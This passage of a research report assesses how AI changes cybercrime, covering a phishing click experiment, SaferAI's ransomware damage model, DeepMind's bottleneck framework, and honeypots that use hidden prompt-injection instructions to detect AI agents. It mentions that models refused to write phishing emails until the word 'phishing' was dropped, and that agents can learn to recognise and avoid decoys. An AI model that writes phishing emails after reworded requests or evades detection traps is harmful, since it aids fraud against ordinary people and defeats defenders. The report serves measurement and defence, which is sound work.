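| AI alone | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% | 1 | $0.05 |
| AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% | 4.4 | $0.05 |

### AI against scammers and against experts

The AI emails got more than four times as many clicks as the ordinary scam email, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. But the experts did just as well without AI. The jump from 12% to 54% therefore shows the effect of a careful, targeted email, whether a person or an AI writes it.

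The relevant comparison depends on what the attacker would have done without AI. A spammer who would have sent the ordinary scam could gain a lot from the AI tool. A spy agency that already writes careful emails by hand might save time but get no extra clicks.

Neither comparison is precise. Only three people clicked on the ordinary scam, so the data are consistent with AI getting anywhere from 1.5 to 14 times as many clicks. The true gap between AI and the experts could be as large as 25 percentage points in either direction. The researchers had planned for a large effect, so they needed only about 100 people. Reliably detecting a 10-point gap between AI and the experts would take around 380 people per group.

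A mistake in the experts' emails makes the comparison even less certain. In 11 of the 24, the link accidentally covered the rest of the message instead of a few words. Eight of those 11 recipients (73%) clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 (38%) who got the email as intended. The difference may be due to chance, but if the oversized link did attract clicks, the AI was better than the experts and the mistake obscured its advantage.

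Everyone in the experts' group also received the same email, and everyone in the scam-email group received another, so each of those click rates measures the response to a single text. Click rates can vary a lot between texts. In 2017, before ChatGPT, Goel, Williams and Dincelli reported sending eight kinds of fake phishing email to 7,225 students. According to *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), 13.3% clicked on average, but 37.3% clicked on the one that made a threat about course registration. With a different scam email as the baseline, Heiding and colleagues could easily have found that AI doubled the click rate, or multiplied it by ten.

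The "human experts" were the researchers themselves, one of whom, Arun Vishwanath, had developed the persuasion method they used. They also put that expertise into the AI's instructions, which were more than 2,000 characters long. A beginner who just asked a chatbot for a phishing email would probably have done worse. Most models refused that request, but complied when the researchers left out the word "phishing".

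### Who got the emails, and how they arrived

The participants answered flyers and emails at universities and received $5 each. They told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field, and agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails". The AI tool started its web searches from those answers, but a criminal would have to find that information some other way. People who expect emails about their field also have more reason to click on one.

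These conditions probably raised the click rate in every group. Even the ordinary scam had a 12% click rate, though the researchers had expected less than 5%. In Verizon's data on simulated phishing, the median email campaign had a click rate of 1.4%. So it would be a mistake to apply the 54% to a company's staff, even if AI's advantage over the ordinary scam is real.

On the other hand, some participants may never have seen their email. Only 60 of the 101 clicked or claimed their reward within a week. Dividing the 45 or so clicks by 60 would give a click rate of about 73%, but that is too high, because the 60 include everyone who clicked but leave out anyone who read the email, ignored it and didn't claim the reward.

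The phishing emails had to pass real mail filters, but the researchers worked around them. They bought new web domains, exchanged a few friendly emails from them to build the domains' reputation, and sent the phishing emails in batches of ten. When filters blocked an ordinary scam email in early tests, the researchers dropped the email or reworded it until it got through. They wanted to measure how people react, not how well filters work, so the click rates apply only to emails that reach an inbox.

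This could make AI look less useful than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that filters stop 80% of ordinary scams and 10% of AI-written emails. If attackers send 1,000 of each, 200 ordinary scams arrive and 24 people click, while 900 AI-written emails arrive and 486 people click, about 20 times as many. But a better filter could reverse the advantage. When Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate emails for suspicion, it flagged all 51 AI-written emails from the experiment and 81% of a set of ordinary phishing emails. GPT-4o flagged only 15% of the AI-written ones.

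### Profit from a thousand emails

If AI gets no more clicks than an expert, it can still make phishing pay better. Heiding and colleagues estimate that it raises profits by up to 50 times. Their calculation amounts to:

profit per email = (click rate × conversion rate × payoff) − (hourly wage × time) − other costs

The conversion rate is the share of clicks that earn the attacker money. The payoff per successful attack is $136, an industry estimate. The wage is what the attacker could earn in an ordinary job, either $2.25 an hour (a global average) or $34.55 (the American average).

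The table applies this formula to 1,000 emails, with a click rate of 54% in every row and the paper's middle conversion rate of 2.35%. That gives 540 clicks, about 13 payments and an income of $1,726.

| Who writes the emails | Hours of work | Profit at $2.25 an hour | Profit at $34.55 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, one email per person | 500 | $591 | −$15,559 |
| AI, one email per person | 17 | $1,638 | $1,100 |
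| Expert, one email per 24 people | 21 | $1,669 | $996 |

The top two rows show that AI nearly triples a low-wage attacker's profit without increasing clicks. For someone who could earn American wages, it makes phishing profitable when it would otherwise be unprofitable. That could draw in new attackers or let existing ones send far more emails.

The bottom row is closer to what the experts did in the experiment. They wrote one email for the whole group, but the paper's profit estimates assume 30 minutes of expert work for every recipient. At the lower wage, the estimated profit is $1.20 an hour for experts and $98 for AI. If each half-hour of expert work reaches 24 people, the experts make about $80 an hour, and AI's hourly profit falls from around 80 times theirs to 1.2 times. The estimate for the ordinary scam has the same problem, since it counts 15 minutes of work per email for a text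 that a spammer could send to thousands.

Heiding and colleagues point out that sending the same email to many people works only if the recipients have something in common. Filters can also spot many copies of the same text more easily. When each email must fit one person, AI probably saves a lot of work. Two of the researchers timed themselves doing the same work by hand and needed about 34 minutes per target. They tried only four targets, but even if they took twice as long as a professional criminal would, the AI would still save most of the work.

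The table also leaves out the cost of building the tool, which the researchers put at 260 hours, or $16,120. They estimate that an attacker would have to target 9,878 people to earn that back at the middle conversion rate, and 45,860 at the lowest.

### From a click to a payment

The least certain number in the calculation is the conversion rate, the share of clicks that earn the attacker money. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate for phishing, so they borrowed rates from legitimate online marketing, from 0.6% for real estate to 7.9% for food and drink. The attacker's income is proportional to this rate, so it is about 13 times higher at the top of the range than at the bottom, and the dollar amounts are only illustrations. The researchers also left out the time an attacker needs to turn a click into money.

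The link in the experiment led to a harmless survey, and nobody had to enter a password, install a program or send money. A real attacker who gets a click might still fail because the victim notices the odd web address, the account needs a second code, or the bank stops the payment. Several participants said they clicked because the project matched their studies, which is a sensible reason to open a link but doesn't mean they would have handed over a password.

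More clicks may not mean more victims. Suppose 1,000 people receive a clever email and 540 click, but only 5% of those enter a password, so the attacker gets 27 passwords. If a crude email to 1,000 people gets 120 clicks, but the people who click are less careful and 25% of them enter a password, the attacker gets 30. The 5% and 25% are made up, but the experiment doesn't rule them out.

### How the 54% became a fact about real attacks

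Microsoft (2025) included the result in its yearly *Digital Defense Report* in October 2025. On a page headed "Phishing landscape", Microsoft first describes how phishing changed over the past year, then gives click rates of 54% for AI-automated emails and 12% for "standard attempts". The page doesn't mention that these rates come from an experiment with 101 people, or that emails by human experts also got 54%. Microsoft cites the preprint in an endnote to a later sentence about profits.

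Readers could easily mistake the 54% for Microsoft's own data. In *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), Microsoft says the report covers trends from July 2024 through June 2025. In a Microsoft summary, the 54% appears next to a figure from 15.9 billion attempts to create accounts, which the company did monitor.

News outlets then changed what AI was being compared with. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* stayed fairly close to Microsoft's wording, with "conventional phishing attempts". The full headline of PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* compares them with "human ones". Paubox, an email security vendor, wrote that Microsoft's report had "measured" 12% for emails "written manually". But the experts' emails were also written manually, and they did as well as the AI's.

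By April 2026 the reported increase had also grown. In *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026), an article about real attackers, Microsoft wrote that "a 450% increase in click-through rates" changes the risk for every organisation. This is presumably the same result, miscalculated. A rate 4.5 times as high is a 350% increase, as Heiding and colleagues wrote. A 450% increase from 12% would be a click rate of 66%, which no group in the experiment reached.

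Verizon's flat figure for phishing is a rough check on whether AI has had this effect in the real world. If successful phishing had become 4.5 times as common and nothing else had changed, phishing's share of breaches would have risen from 16% to 46%.

### Newer experiments and real campaigns

The AI in this experiment is now two years old. Heiding and colleagues would have left 71% of its emails unchanged, compared with 25% of the AI emails in an earlier study, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023). These figures are the researchers' own ratings and don't measure clicks, but they suggest fast progress. Today's models could well get more clicks than the human experts, and repeating the experiment with the same design and several hundred people per group would show whether they do.

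Some newer studies measure opinions rather than clicks. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) showed one group three AI-written emails and another group three real spear-phishing emails from an industry database, with two harmless emails mixed into each set. People found the AI emails less suspicious. Real criminals' emails are a better comparison than a single reworked scam, but the database probably lacks the most convincing ones, because emails usually get into it after someone recognises them as phishing. The real emails were also written for other people, so any personal details would look odd. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) varied how much an AI-written email contained about the recipient's workplace and asked people whether they would click. What people say they would do when they are thinking about an email may differ a lot from what they do on a busy morning.

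Heiding and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Weinz and colleagues that tested AI-written phishing on employees at three organisations, alongside traditional phishing and emails with QR codes. Testing employees at work avoids the problem of volunteers who expect marketing emails, though a click still doesn't mean that anything would be stolen.

Published figures on real campaigns mostly count how many people were reached. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) describes an automated campaign of business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate a colleague or supplier to get money. It reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. About 36,000 of them would have clicked at a click rate of 54%, but fewer than 1,000 at 1.4%. An automated campaign also doesn't necessarily use AI to write its emails, and this kind of fraud often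 asks for a reply or a bank transfer, so there may be no link to click.

Email clicks are also a poor guide to fraud by phone or chat. Microsoft's 2025 report describes ransomware gangs moving from phishing emails to phone calls and fake technical support. In the attacks its Defender Experts team reported to customers, the most common way in was ClickFix (47%), which tricks people into pasting a malicious command into their own computer, followed by phishing (35%). Heiding and colleagues hope to test voice and social media next, and to follow what happens after the click. A useful test of voice scams would compare how many people transfer money or reveal a password to an AI caller and to a practised human one, since answering the phone is roughly equivalent to just opening an email.

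## A risk model that turns test scores into forecasts of harm

In a December 2025 report led by SaferAI, Murray and colleagues use an AI model's scores on hacking tests to calculate how much damage, in dollars, attackers would do in a year with the model's help. They try to model the whole attack, whereas phishing experiments measure one step and breach statistics leave out failed attacks. They call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

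They built nine models, each for a different kind of attack: invoice fraud by lone amateurs, data theft with bought passwords, theft of passwords for resale, flooding a website with traffic, ransomware against small and against large companies, sabotage of small and of large power companies, and espionage by a top state agency. They favoured common attacks and kept only those where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. AI increases the damage in seven of the nine models, but because of that selection rule, the result isn't evidence that AI helps with most kinds of attack.

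### The baseline without AI

Each model starts from a baseline, which is an estimate of the damage without AI. The researchers built these baselines from threat reports and past cases, and an expert reviewed them. They published one in full, for ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees. In it, gangs of about ten people get in through a flaw in an internet-facing system, steal the company's files and encrypt the originals.

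To estimate the number of gangs, they started with about 700 ransomware affiliates and assumed that 200 were gangs of this size. They then assumed that 40% of those gangs attack companies of this size, that 40% of these gangs both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the gangs that do both get in through software flaws. This gives about ten gangs, with a plausible range of one to 40.

The model's success rate is based on the ATT&CK tactics where a failure would stop the attack. Each step has a probability that assumes the previous step worked, and multiplying these probabilities gives a 6.4% chance that the whole attack succeeds. With 200 attempts per gang each year and about $0.8 million in damage per success, the estimated total is $102 million a year.

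### From puzzle scores to probabilities

Murray and colleagues estimated the effect of AI using two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid rewards for. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts, in effect, how likely the gang would be to succeed at a given step if an AI could do every task up to a certain difficulty.

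The benchmarks fit some steps better than others. BountyBench includes attacks on internet-facing software, so it is directly relevant to initial access. For ransom negotiations, the researchers used Cybench because its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well the gang could encrypt files. They acknowledge that neither benchmark is ideal for this.

Turning a score into a place on the difficulty scale is also awkward. The researchers ranked BountyBench's 47 tasks from easiest to hardest, and the best system they found had solved tasks 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. Those ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the system as able to do the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. In fact, it had failed 12 of those 14 and solved three harder ones.

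The answers came from a Delphi study, a method that RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts make estimates separately, see one another's reasoning, and then revise. Nine of the 43 invited cybersecurity experts took part. For each question, they gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between the two. The ransomware model has ten factors with five difficulty levels each, so every expert had to answer 50 such questions twice.

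The discussion between the rounds shows why a hacking score may be a poor guide to some factors. Some experts doubted that AI would create many new ransomware gangs, because the main obstacle to becoming an affiliate isn't technical. LockBit had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought new gangs could reuse old ransomware code without joining an existing gang. Some answers were also odd. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline without it, and another gave the same number for every difficulty level.

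Estimating this one scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to SaferAI's follow-up post, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst. A human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

Murray and colleagues combined the estimates using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each box is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. One arrow runs from the BountyBench score to the chance of initial access. That chance is about 66% if the AI can do the 14 easiest tasks and 77% if it can do the hardest. Someone who thinks the two levels are equally likely would get about 71%, which would also change the estimate of total damage. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber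 Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using Bayesian networks to decide how much AI risk is too much.

Finally, a computer draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a range of totals.

### The ransomware scenario with and without AI

The published numbers are enough to work through a simplified version, which multiplies only the most likely values. The estimates with AI come from the simulated experts because the report doesn't list the human experts' numbers. The ranges in brackets run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

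| Step | Without AI | With the best AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% (25–90%) | 66% (18–93%) |
| Running malicious code | 50% (20–90%) | 61% (10–92%) |
| Gaining administrator's rights | 70% (25–90%) | 76% (18–95%) |
| Moving to other machines | 65% (50–80%) | 70% (45–86%) |
| Encrypting the files | 80% (60–90%) | 82% (69–93%) |
| Four easier steps combined, not re-estimated | 59% | 59% |
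| Whole attack | 6.4% | 10.4% |

No single step improves by more than 11 percentage points, but together the improvements raise the overall success rate by more than half. The other factors rise too.

| Factor | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that can do the hardest chosen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per gang each year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Success rate | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
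| Damage per success | $0.815m | $0.915m | $0.947m |
| Damage per year | $104m | $246m | about $550m |

In this version, AI multiplies the damage by 2.4, and better AI would multiply it by more than five. The strongest models have become much better at hacking since October 2025, so the right-hand column may be closer to the present than the middle one. The estimates stop at that column because further progress can't change them once an AI can do the hardest of the chosen tasks.

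The success rate is very uncertain, ranging from 0.4% to 15% with 2025 AI in the full simulation. If the other three factors stay at their middle-column values, the total is $10 million at a 0.4% success rate and $357 million at 15%. Uncertainty about this one factor therefore changes the total 34-fold, while AI's estimated effect on all four factors changes it 2.4-fold.

The 2.4 could still be right. If gangs without AI really succeed 2% of the time and AI raises this in the same proportion, to 3.3%, the damage is much lower but the uplift is the same. However, the proportion is uncertain too. For all five re-estimated steps, the range with AI includes the value without it.

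When every factor varies at once, the simulated total with 2025 AI ranges from $9 million to $1.75 billion a year. With AI that can do the hardest tasks, it ranges from $30 million to $2.9 billion. Comparing the most likely total with 2025 AI, $103 million, to the $102 million without AI would wrongly suggest that the model shows no uplift, because the two figures are calculated differently. The $102 million is the product of the factors' most likely values, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, a peak that lies far below such a product.

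### Where people and language models disagreed

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower. These differences compound, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total damage were sometimes more than ten times the simulated ones.

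The close match on probabilities is less impressive than it sounds, because everyone saw the baseline values and a step that already works 80% of the time can't improve by more than 20 points. The number of gangs has no such ceiling, so the experts had to rely on their own view of how criminals would respond, and they disagreed with one another most on this estimate. Claude was also presumably trained on many of the same threat reports the experts had read, so its agreement with them isn't independent confirmation.

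The two groups also seem to disagree about where AI helps. SaferAI reports that, in the human experts' estimates, most of the increase in the success rate from 2025 AI comes at the step of gaining administrator's rights. In the simulated experts' most likely values, the largest increase is in running malicious code. This matters because one proposed use of the model is to help defenders choose which step to protect.

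AI appears to reduce the damage in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. One explanation Claude gave is that AI tools can mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. In an invented example, nine in ten successful attacks cost the victim $1 million and one in ten costs $20 million, an average of $2.9 million. If a simulated expert estimates the cost with AI as "about $1 million, give or take half a million", the average falls by 66%, only because the estimate leaves out the rare expensive attacks.

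*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested simulated experts more thoroughly. Fritz had also worked on the original report. The study gave panels of language models all but one of the success rates of AI agents on three hacking benchmarks and asked them to predict the missing one. Predictions from the two strongest models tested were off by about five percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. But the panelists' ranges were often too narrow, containing the true value in only 39 to 80% of cases.

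This is good evidence that language models can predict how AI agents do on tests, but weak evidence that they can do the harder task of predicting what criminals will do with those agents.

Lorenz and Fritz also reran the ransomware study and found a consistent gap between human and model estimates on one question. They traced it to ambiguous wording about what the experts should take as given, and the estimates agreed once the instructions were clearer. Such wording can change an estimate substantially. In a hypothetical two-step attack, half the companies are weak and half are strong, and each step works 90% of the time against weak companies and 10% of the time against strong ones. Each step works 50% of the time on average, so an expert who estimates the steps separately would multiply 50% by 50% and get 25%. The true rate is 41%, because an attacker who gets past the first step is probably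 inside a weak company, where the second step usually works too.

### What the numbers rest on

The estimate of damage per attack has the best evidence. The recovery cost of $650,000 comes from a Sophos survey of companies of about the right size. The ransom estimate is less certain. Sophos reported an average payment of $106,000, which Murray and colleagues took to be a median and multiplied by about five to estimate the mean. But if $106,000 was already the mean, the damage per attack would fall by only 16%, because ransoms are a small part of it.

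The step probabilities are mostly based on judgement. The researchers looked up facts such as how many companies use security software that can spot intruders, then chose a number that seemed to fit. They note that data on how often each step succeeds is rare.

The number of attempts is the weakest factor. LockBit's 190 or so affiliates had more than 2,500 victims in four years, about three per affiliate each year. Murray and colleagues treat each affiliate as one person with three or four successes a year, assume that 10% of attempts succeed, and get 350 attempts a year for a gang of ten. But when they count gangs, they treat each affiliate as a whole gang. If LockBit's affiliates were gangs too, the same reasoning would give 35 attempts a year per gang. They settle on 200, partly because they estimate that a gang could handle about 150.

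One check against outside data favours the higher figure. If all ransomware attackers earned as much per person as the model implies, they would collect about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million in 2024. But ransom income depends only on how many attacks succeed, so it can't show what share of attempts succeed. A gang with 200 attempts and a 6.4% success rate has about 13 victims, as does a gang with 20 attempts and a 64% success rate.

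AI could raise the success rate of a gang that already succeeds 64% of the time by at most about half, but it could in principle raise a 6.4% success rate more than fifteenfold. Estimating the potential uplift therefore requires a count of failed attempts, even with a perfect record of today's ransom payments.

Multiplying guesses adds no new information about attackers, so the model mostly restates opinion. But it shows what those opinions imply when combined, which is hard to work out in one's head. It also makes mistakes easier to find. If the researchers had published only the $102 million figure, nobody could have spotted the confusion over LockBit's affiliates.

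### The argument for explicit guesses

SaferAI defends the project in roughly this way, comparing it with WASH-1400, a 1975 study of nuclear reactors that was the first to estimate the probability of serious accidents systematically. Critics attacked its numbers, and the American nuclear regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators worried about, and the accident at Three Mile Island that year began with such events. Because the study's assumptions were written down, later researchers could correct them one at a time.

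The comparison is encouraging but limited, because engineers can count how often a pump fails, and pumps don't adapt to new defences as attackers can. Murray and colleagues assume that defences stay the same, that every attacker in a scenario uses AI, and that safeguards don't stop them. Their model therefore estimates harm under those assumptions and doesn't predict what will happen. If only half the gangs in the simplified version used AI, the estimated damage would fall from $246 million to about $175 million.

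In the comments on SaferAI's post, a critic argued that it would be better to show cybersecurity experts a new AI model and ask them directly how much damage it would cause. Experts could allow for things the risk model leaves out, such as a rush of new attacks if one kind became very profitable, or better defences once losses mounted. The authors replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that each expert might imagine a different scenario when asked a broad one. The critic wasn't persuaded, arguing that if experts agree about the steps but not the total, they presumably disagree about how to combine the steps, and that the risk model hides this disagreement by combining them in one fixed way.

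The critic seems right that the model's structure deserves as much doubt as its numbers. SaferAI wants to try both approaches and use the broad estimates to correct the detailed ones. But if the two disagreed, only real attacks could show which was closer, and SaferAI wrote that it hadn't yet checked the model against incident data. It also plans to add evidence from cyber ranges and incident trackers. A randomised trial like RAND's could replace some of the guesses about individual steps with measurements.

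### Looking for the expensive step

Google DeepMind had published a less ambitious method earlier in 2025. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes how to find bottlenecks, the steps that take attackers the most time, money or skill, and test whether AI makes those steps quick, inexpensive or easy. The method doesn't estimate total damage.

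Suppose an attack takes 250 hours of work, including 200 to find a software flaw and five to write a convincing email. An AI that halves the time spent on the email saves 1% of the work, while one that finds the flaw in 20 hours saves 72%.

The DeepMind researchers chose realistic attacks by analysing more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and drawing up seven typical attack chains. They used records of past breaches and experts' estimates to identify the steps that demand substantial resources from attackers. Then they selected 50 unpublished challenges and proposed to measure how long the AI takes, how often it succeeds, how much skill the user needs, and how easily the AI can repeat the task on other targets. They compare this to measuring inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods. The model they tested, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved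 11 of the 50 challenges, including only one of the 12 hard ones. That result is now only of historical interest, but the method can be reused on any newer model.

The main advantage of DeepMind's approach over SaferAI's is that researchers can directly measure the time and cost of a step with and without AI. Choosing the steps still involves judgement, and DeepMind, like SaferAI, favoured attacks where AI seemed likely to help. Researchers also can't tell from a fall in costs how many more attacks will follow. If gangs already have all the victims they can handle, or can't launder more money, cheaper break-ins may lead to few extra attacks.

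*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published in July 2026 by the research institute GovAI, combines the two approaches. It identifies a single bottleneck for worms that spread by themselves and destroy data, which is the ability to write "elite exploits" that take over widely used software without the user doing anything. It then uses past worms and a pilot survey of experts and forecasters to estimate the harm. The paper concludes that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write such exploits, the extra damage could plausibly reach billions of dollars a year. Researchers could measure that share fairly directly by giving moderately skilled people an AI and counting how many succeed. The damage also depends on how many of those people would want to release a worm.

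## What forecasters would need to measure

SaferAI's risk model relies partly on guesses about how many attacks each gang attempts and how many fail. Better counts of both would help forecasters a great deal. Some existing systems could supply part of the missing data, and researchers have proposed others.

### Decoys that catch AI agents

A honeypot records every attack on it, including the ones that fail, so it shows the total number of attacks it received, a figure that registers and misuse reports lack. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes one built at Palisade Research to count AI agents among ordinary attackers. It imitates a poorly secured server that accepts logins over SSH, a standard way to control a computer remotely. The researchers ran it at ten internet addresses in various countries, gave it domain names that suggest government or defence work, and listed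 it on search engines that hackers use to find targets.

Nearly all the visitors are simple bots. Reworr and Volkov pick out the agents by hiding instructions in the text that the server displays, a trick called prompt injection. One instruction reads like an urgent message from the agent's own user, asking it to enter the command "cat8193" before doing anything else. A simple bot can't understand the message and a human has little reason to obey it, but a language model might. The researchers also measure how quickly visitors respond. Their own test agents, which ran on GPT-4o, typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while a person needs several seconds to read and type. A visitor that obeys is classed as a potential agent, or as a confirmed agent if it also responds quickly.

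| Date | Attempts so far | Potential agents | Confirmed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, after about three months | 8.1 million | 8 | not given |
| December 2025 | 16.6 million | 14 | 3 |
| Early 2026 | over 21 million | 14 | 3 |

The December figures come from Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* dashboard. The latest figures are in a report by Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

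The honeypot found about one potential agent per million attempts in its first three months, and about half as many per million after that. With so few cases, the drop could easily be due to chance. But if agents had become more common, as Miessler's register suggests, the rate should have risen. The detector may have got worse, because developers increasingly train models to ignore instructions in text they read, and many newer models think for much longer than 1.7 seconds before they act.

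Agents were rare among the mass of attacks on this kind of server, even if the honeypot detected only one in a hundred of them. In that case, the true number would be about 1,400, or one in 15,000 attempts. We can infer very little from this about attackers who choose a particular company, since they have no reason to visit a decoy on the open internet.

Forecasters should also ask for counts of both attempts and attackers, because AI's share of each can be very different. According to the dashboard, the 14 potential agents were 14 attempts from only seven internet addresses, so there may have been seven attackers or fewer. A single address made more than 156,000 attempts. If one bot guesses 156,000 passwords and one agent gets in on its first try, AI accounts for a tiny fraction of the attempts but half of the attackers.

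Some of the 14 may not be agents. One visitor obeyed the hidden instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov suspect it was a person playing along. The honeypot also cannot distinguish a criminal's agent from one that a researcher is testing.

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that doesn't rely on tricking the agent. Its decoys offer something an attacker wants, such as access keys, but release it only after the visitor does something revealing. One decoy requires a written record of a change to the system. Models write such records differently, so the researchers compare the text with samples from known models. Another test leaves a request unanswered and measures how long the agent's software waits before giving up. In trials with agents whose identity they knew, the researchers picked the right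 model out of 15 at least 90% of the time, and the right agent software out of four 92% of the time. Some models were told to give a false name, but their writing still provided useful clues.

This method could show when attackers move from Claude or ChatGPT to open-weight models, which AI companies can't show. But if a text comes from a model outside the 15 known models, the method may attribute it to whichever of them is closest.

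Attackers can also learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an AI hacking tool that recognised 97% of open-source honeypots when its instructions included a list of warning signs, compared with 19% without the list. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a honeypot one year without the list, and 5,000 visit the next year with it. If agents leave whenever they recognise a decoy, the number that stay falls by 81%, from 810 to 150, even though five times as many visited.

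Publishing how the traps work makes them easier for attackers to evade. Reworr and Volkov printed their hidden instructions, and Pasquini and colleagues released their code. An operator could instead publish monthly totals and keep the current traps secret, but then outsiders couldn't check the totals. A good compromise would be to have an independent tester send known agents to the decoys every few months and publish the share that the traps catch. If that share fell from 60% to 20%, forecasters could adjust the totals to account for the drop. Such a test would make Palisade's figures much easier to interpret.

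Mittelsteadt and colleagues want existing honeypot operators to start recording AI agents. Amazon, for instance, runs tens of thousands of sensors in a network called MadPot. A simple decoy costs a few thousand dollars, and a large network costs tens of millions. They also suggest decoys with defences of varying difficulty, which could provide a real success rate. If the share of agents that got through the same defences rose from 10% to 30%, attackers' agents would have improved, unless weaker agents had stopped coming. But attackers can leave false trails. Some once fed honeypots the web addresses of legitimate security companies, and other operators then blocked those companies.

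### Compulsory reports from victims

Decoys can't show how many real companies attackers get into. In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) could help measure that. Under the law, companies in sectors such as healthcare will have to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy estimates that the proposed rule would cover about 315,000 businesses.

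None of these companies has to report yet. CISA published the proposed rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for the final one. According to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026), CISA sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, and it was still awaiting approval on 10 November. The text isn't public. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, lists the points companies may still try to change, including who must report and what a report must contain. If the rule takes effect during 2027, the first full calendar year of data will be 2028.

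According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, the proposal covers only substantial events that "actually" jeopardise a system or its information. That would leave out most failed attempts, so the reports couldn't provide a success rate. They could still provide the share of covered companies that suffer a serious incident each year, which Verizon's collection lacks. If 3,150 of the 315,000 companies reported one, the share would be 1%.

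But the early trend in reports will be misleading. Suppose serious incidents stay at 4,000 a year, but 40% of victims report in the first year and 80% in the second, as companies learn about the rule. Reports would double from 1,600 to 3,200. CISA could estimate how many victims don't report by comparing the reports with insurers' claims or with the names on ransomware leak sites, though those lists also have errors.

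It is also unclear whether victims will have to report what they know about AI. On 9 November CISA revised its existing incident report form. Victims now state whether the incident involved malware, deception, hacking techniques or an insider, and describe what they saw in ATT&CK terms. *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026) doesn't mention a question about AI, and neither does Mascellino. Victims could perhaps use the AI techniques that MITRE added in October, if the form includes them. For now only federal civilian agencies have to report, and CISA plans a separate form for CIRCIA, so it could still add a question there.

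Asking victims only whether AI was involved, yes or no, would produce bad statistics. Suppose 50 of 1,000 victims tick "yes", and 900 of those who tick "no" never looked for signs of AI. The answers would suggest that AI played a part in 5% of incidents, even though half of the victims who looked found signs of it. Neither 5% nor 50% is a good estimate for all 1,000, because victims are more likely to look when they already suspect AI. The form should at least have separate answers for "looked and found nothing" and "didn't look", and a space to describe the evidence.

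The European Union's NIS2 directive similarly requires a first warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident and a fuller report within 72. In November 2025, Britain's government introduced a bill with the same deadlines. NIS2 also lets companies report near misses, events that could have done damage but didn't, making it one of the few official channels for reporting failed attacks. But near-miss reports are voluntary, so a rise in them might only mean that companies had become more willing to report.

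### A bureau of cyber statistics

In 2020, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to review American cyber strategy, proposed a Bureau of Cyber Statistics. Congress adopted many of the commission's other proposals in its defence law for 2021 but left this one out.

A bureau could choose organisations at random every year and ask them all the same questions, whether or not they had been attacked. Neither Verizon nor CISA does this, but Britain's government already runs a similar yearly survey, the Cyber Security Breaches Survey. The main obstacle is sample size, because serious breaches are rare. If the share of companies with a serious breach rose from 3% to 4% in a year, yearly samples of 1,000 companies would show a rise from about 30 breaches to 40. Chance alone would produce a difference of at least one percentage point more than a fifth of the time in samples of that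 size, but almost never in samples of 10,000.

Surveys work well for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had to shut down its systems. They work badly for money lost, as Florêncio and Herley showed, and for failed attacks, which most companies don't notice. To count failed attacks, a bureau could pay a random sample of companies to install the same monitoring software. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose that governments study a shared network of sensors for detecting agents. The network is meant for early warning, but it could also supply statistics if the companies were chosen at random, since volunteers would probably be the companies with the best security.

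### Matching banned accounts to victims

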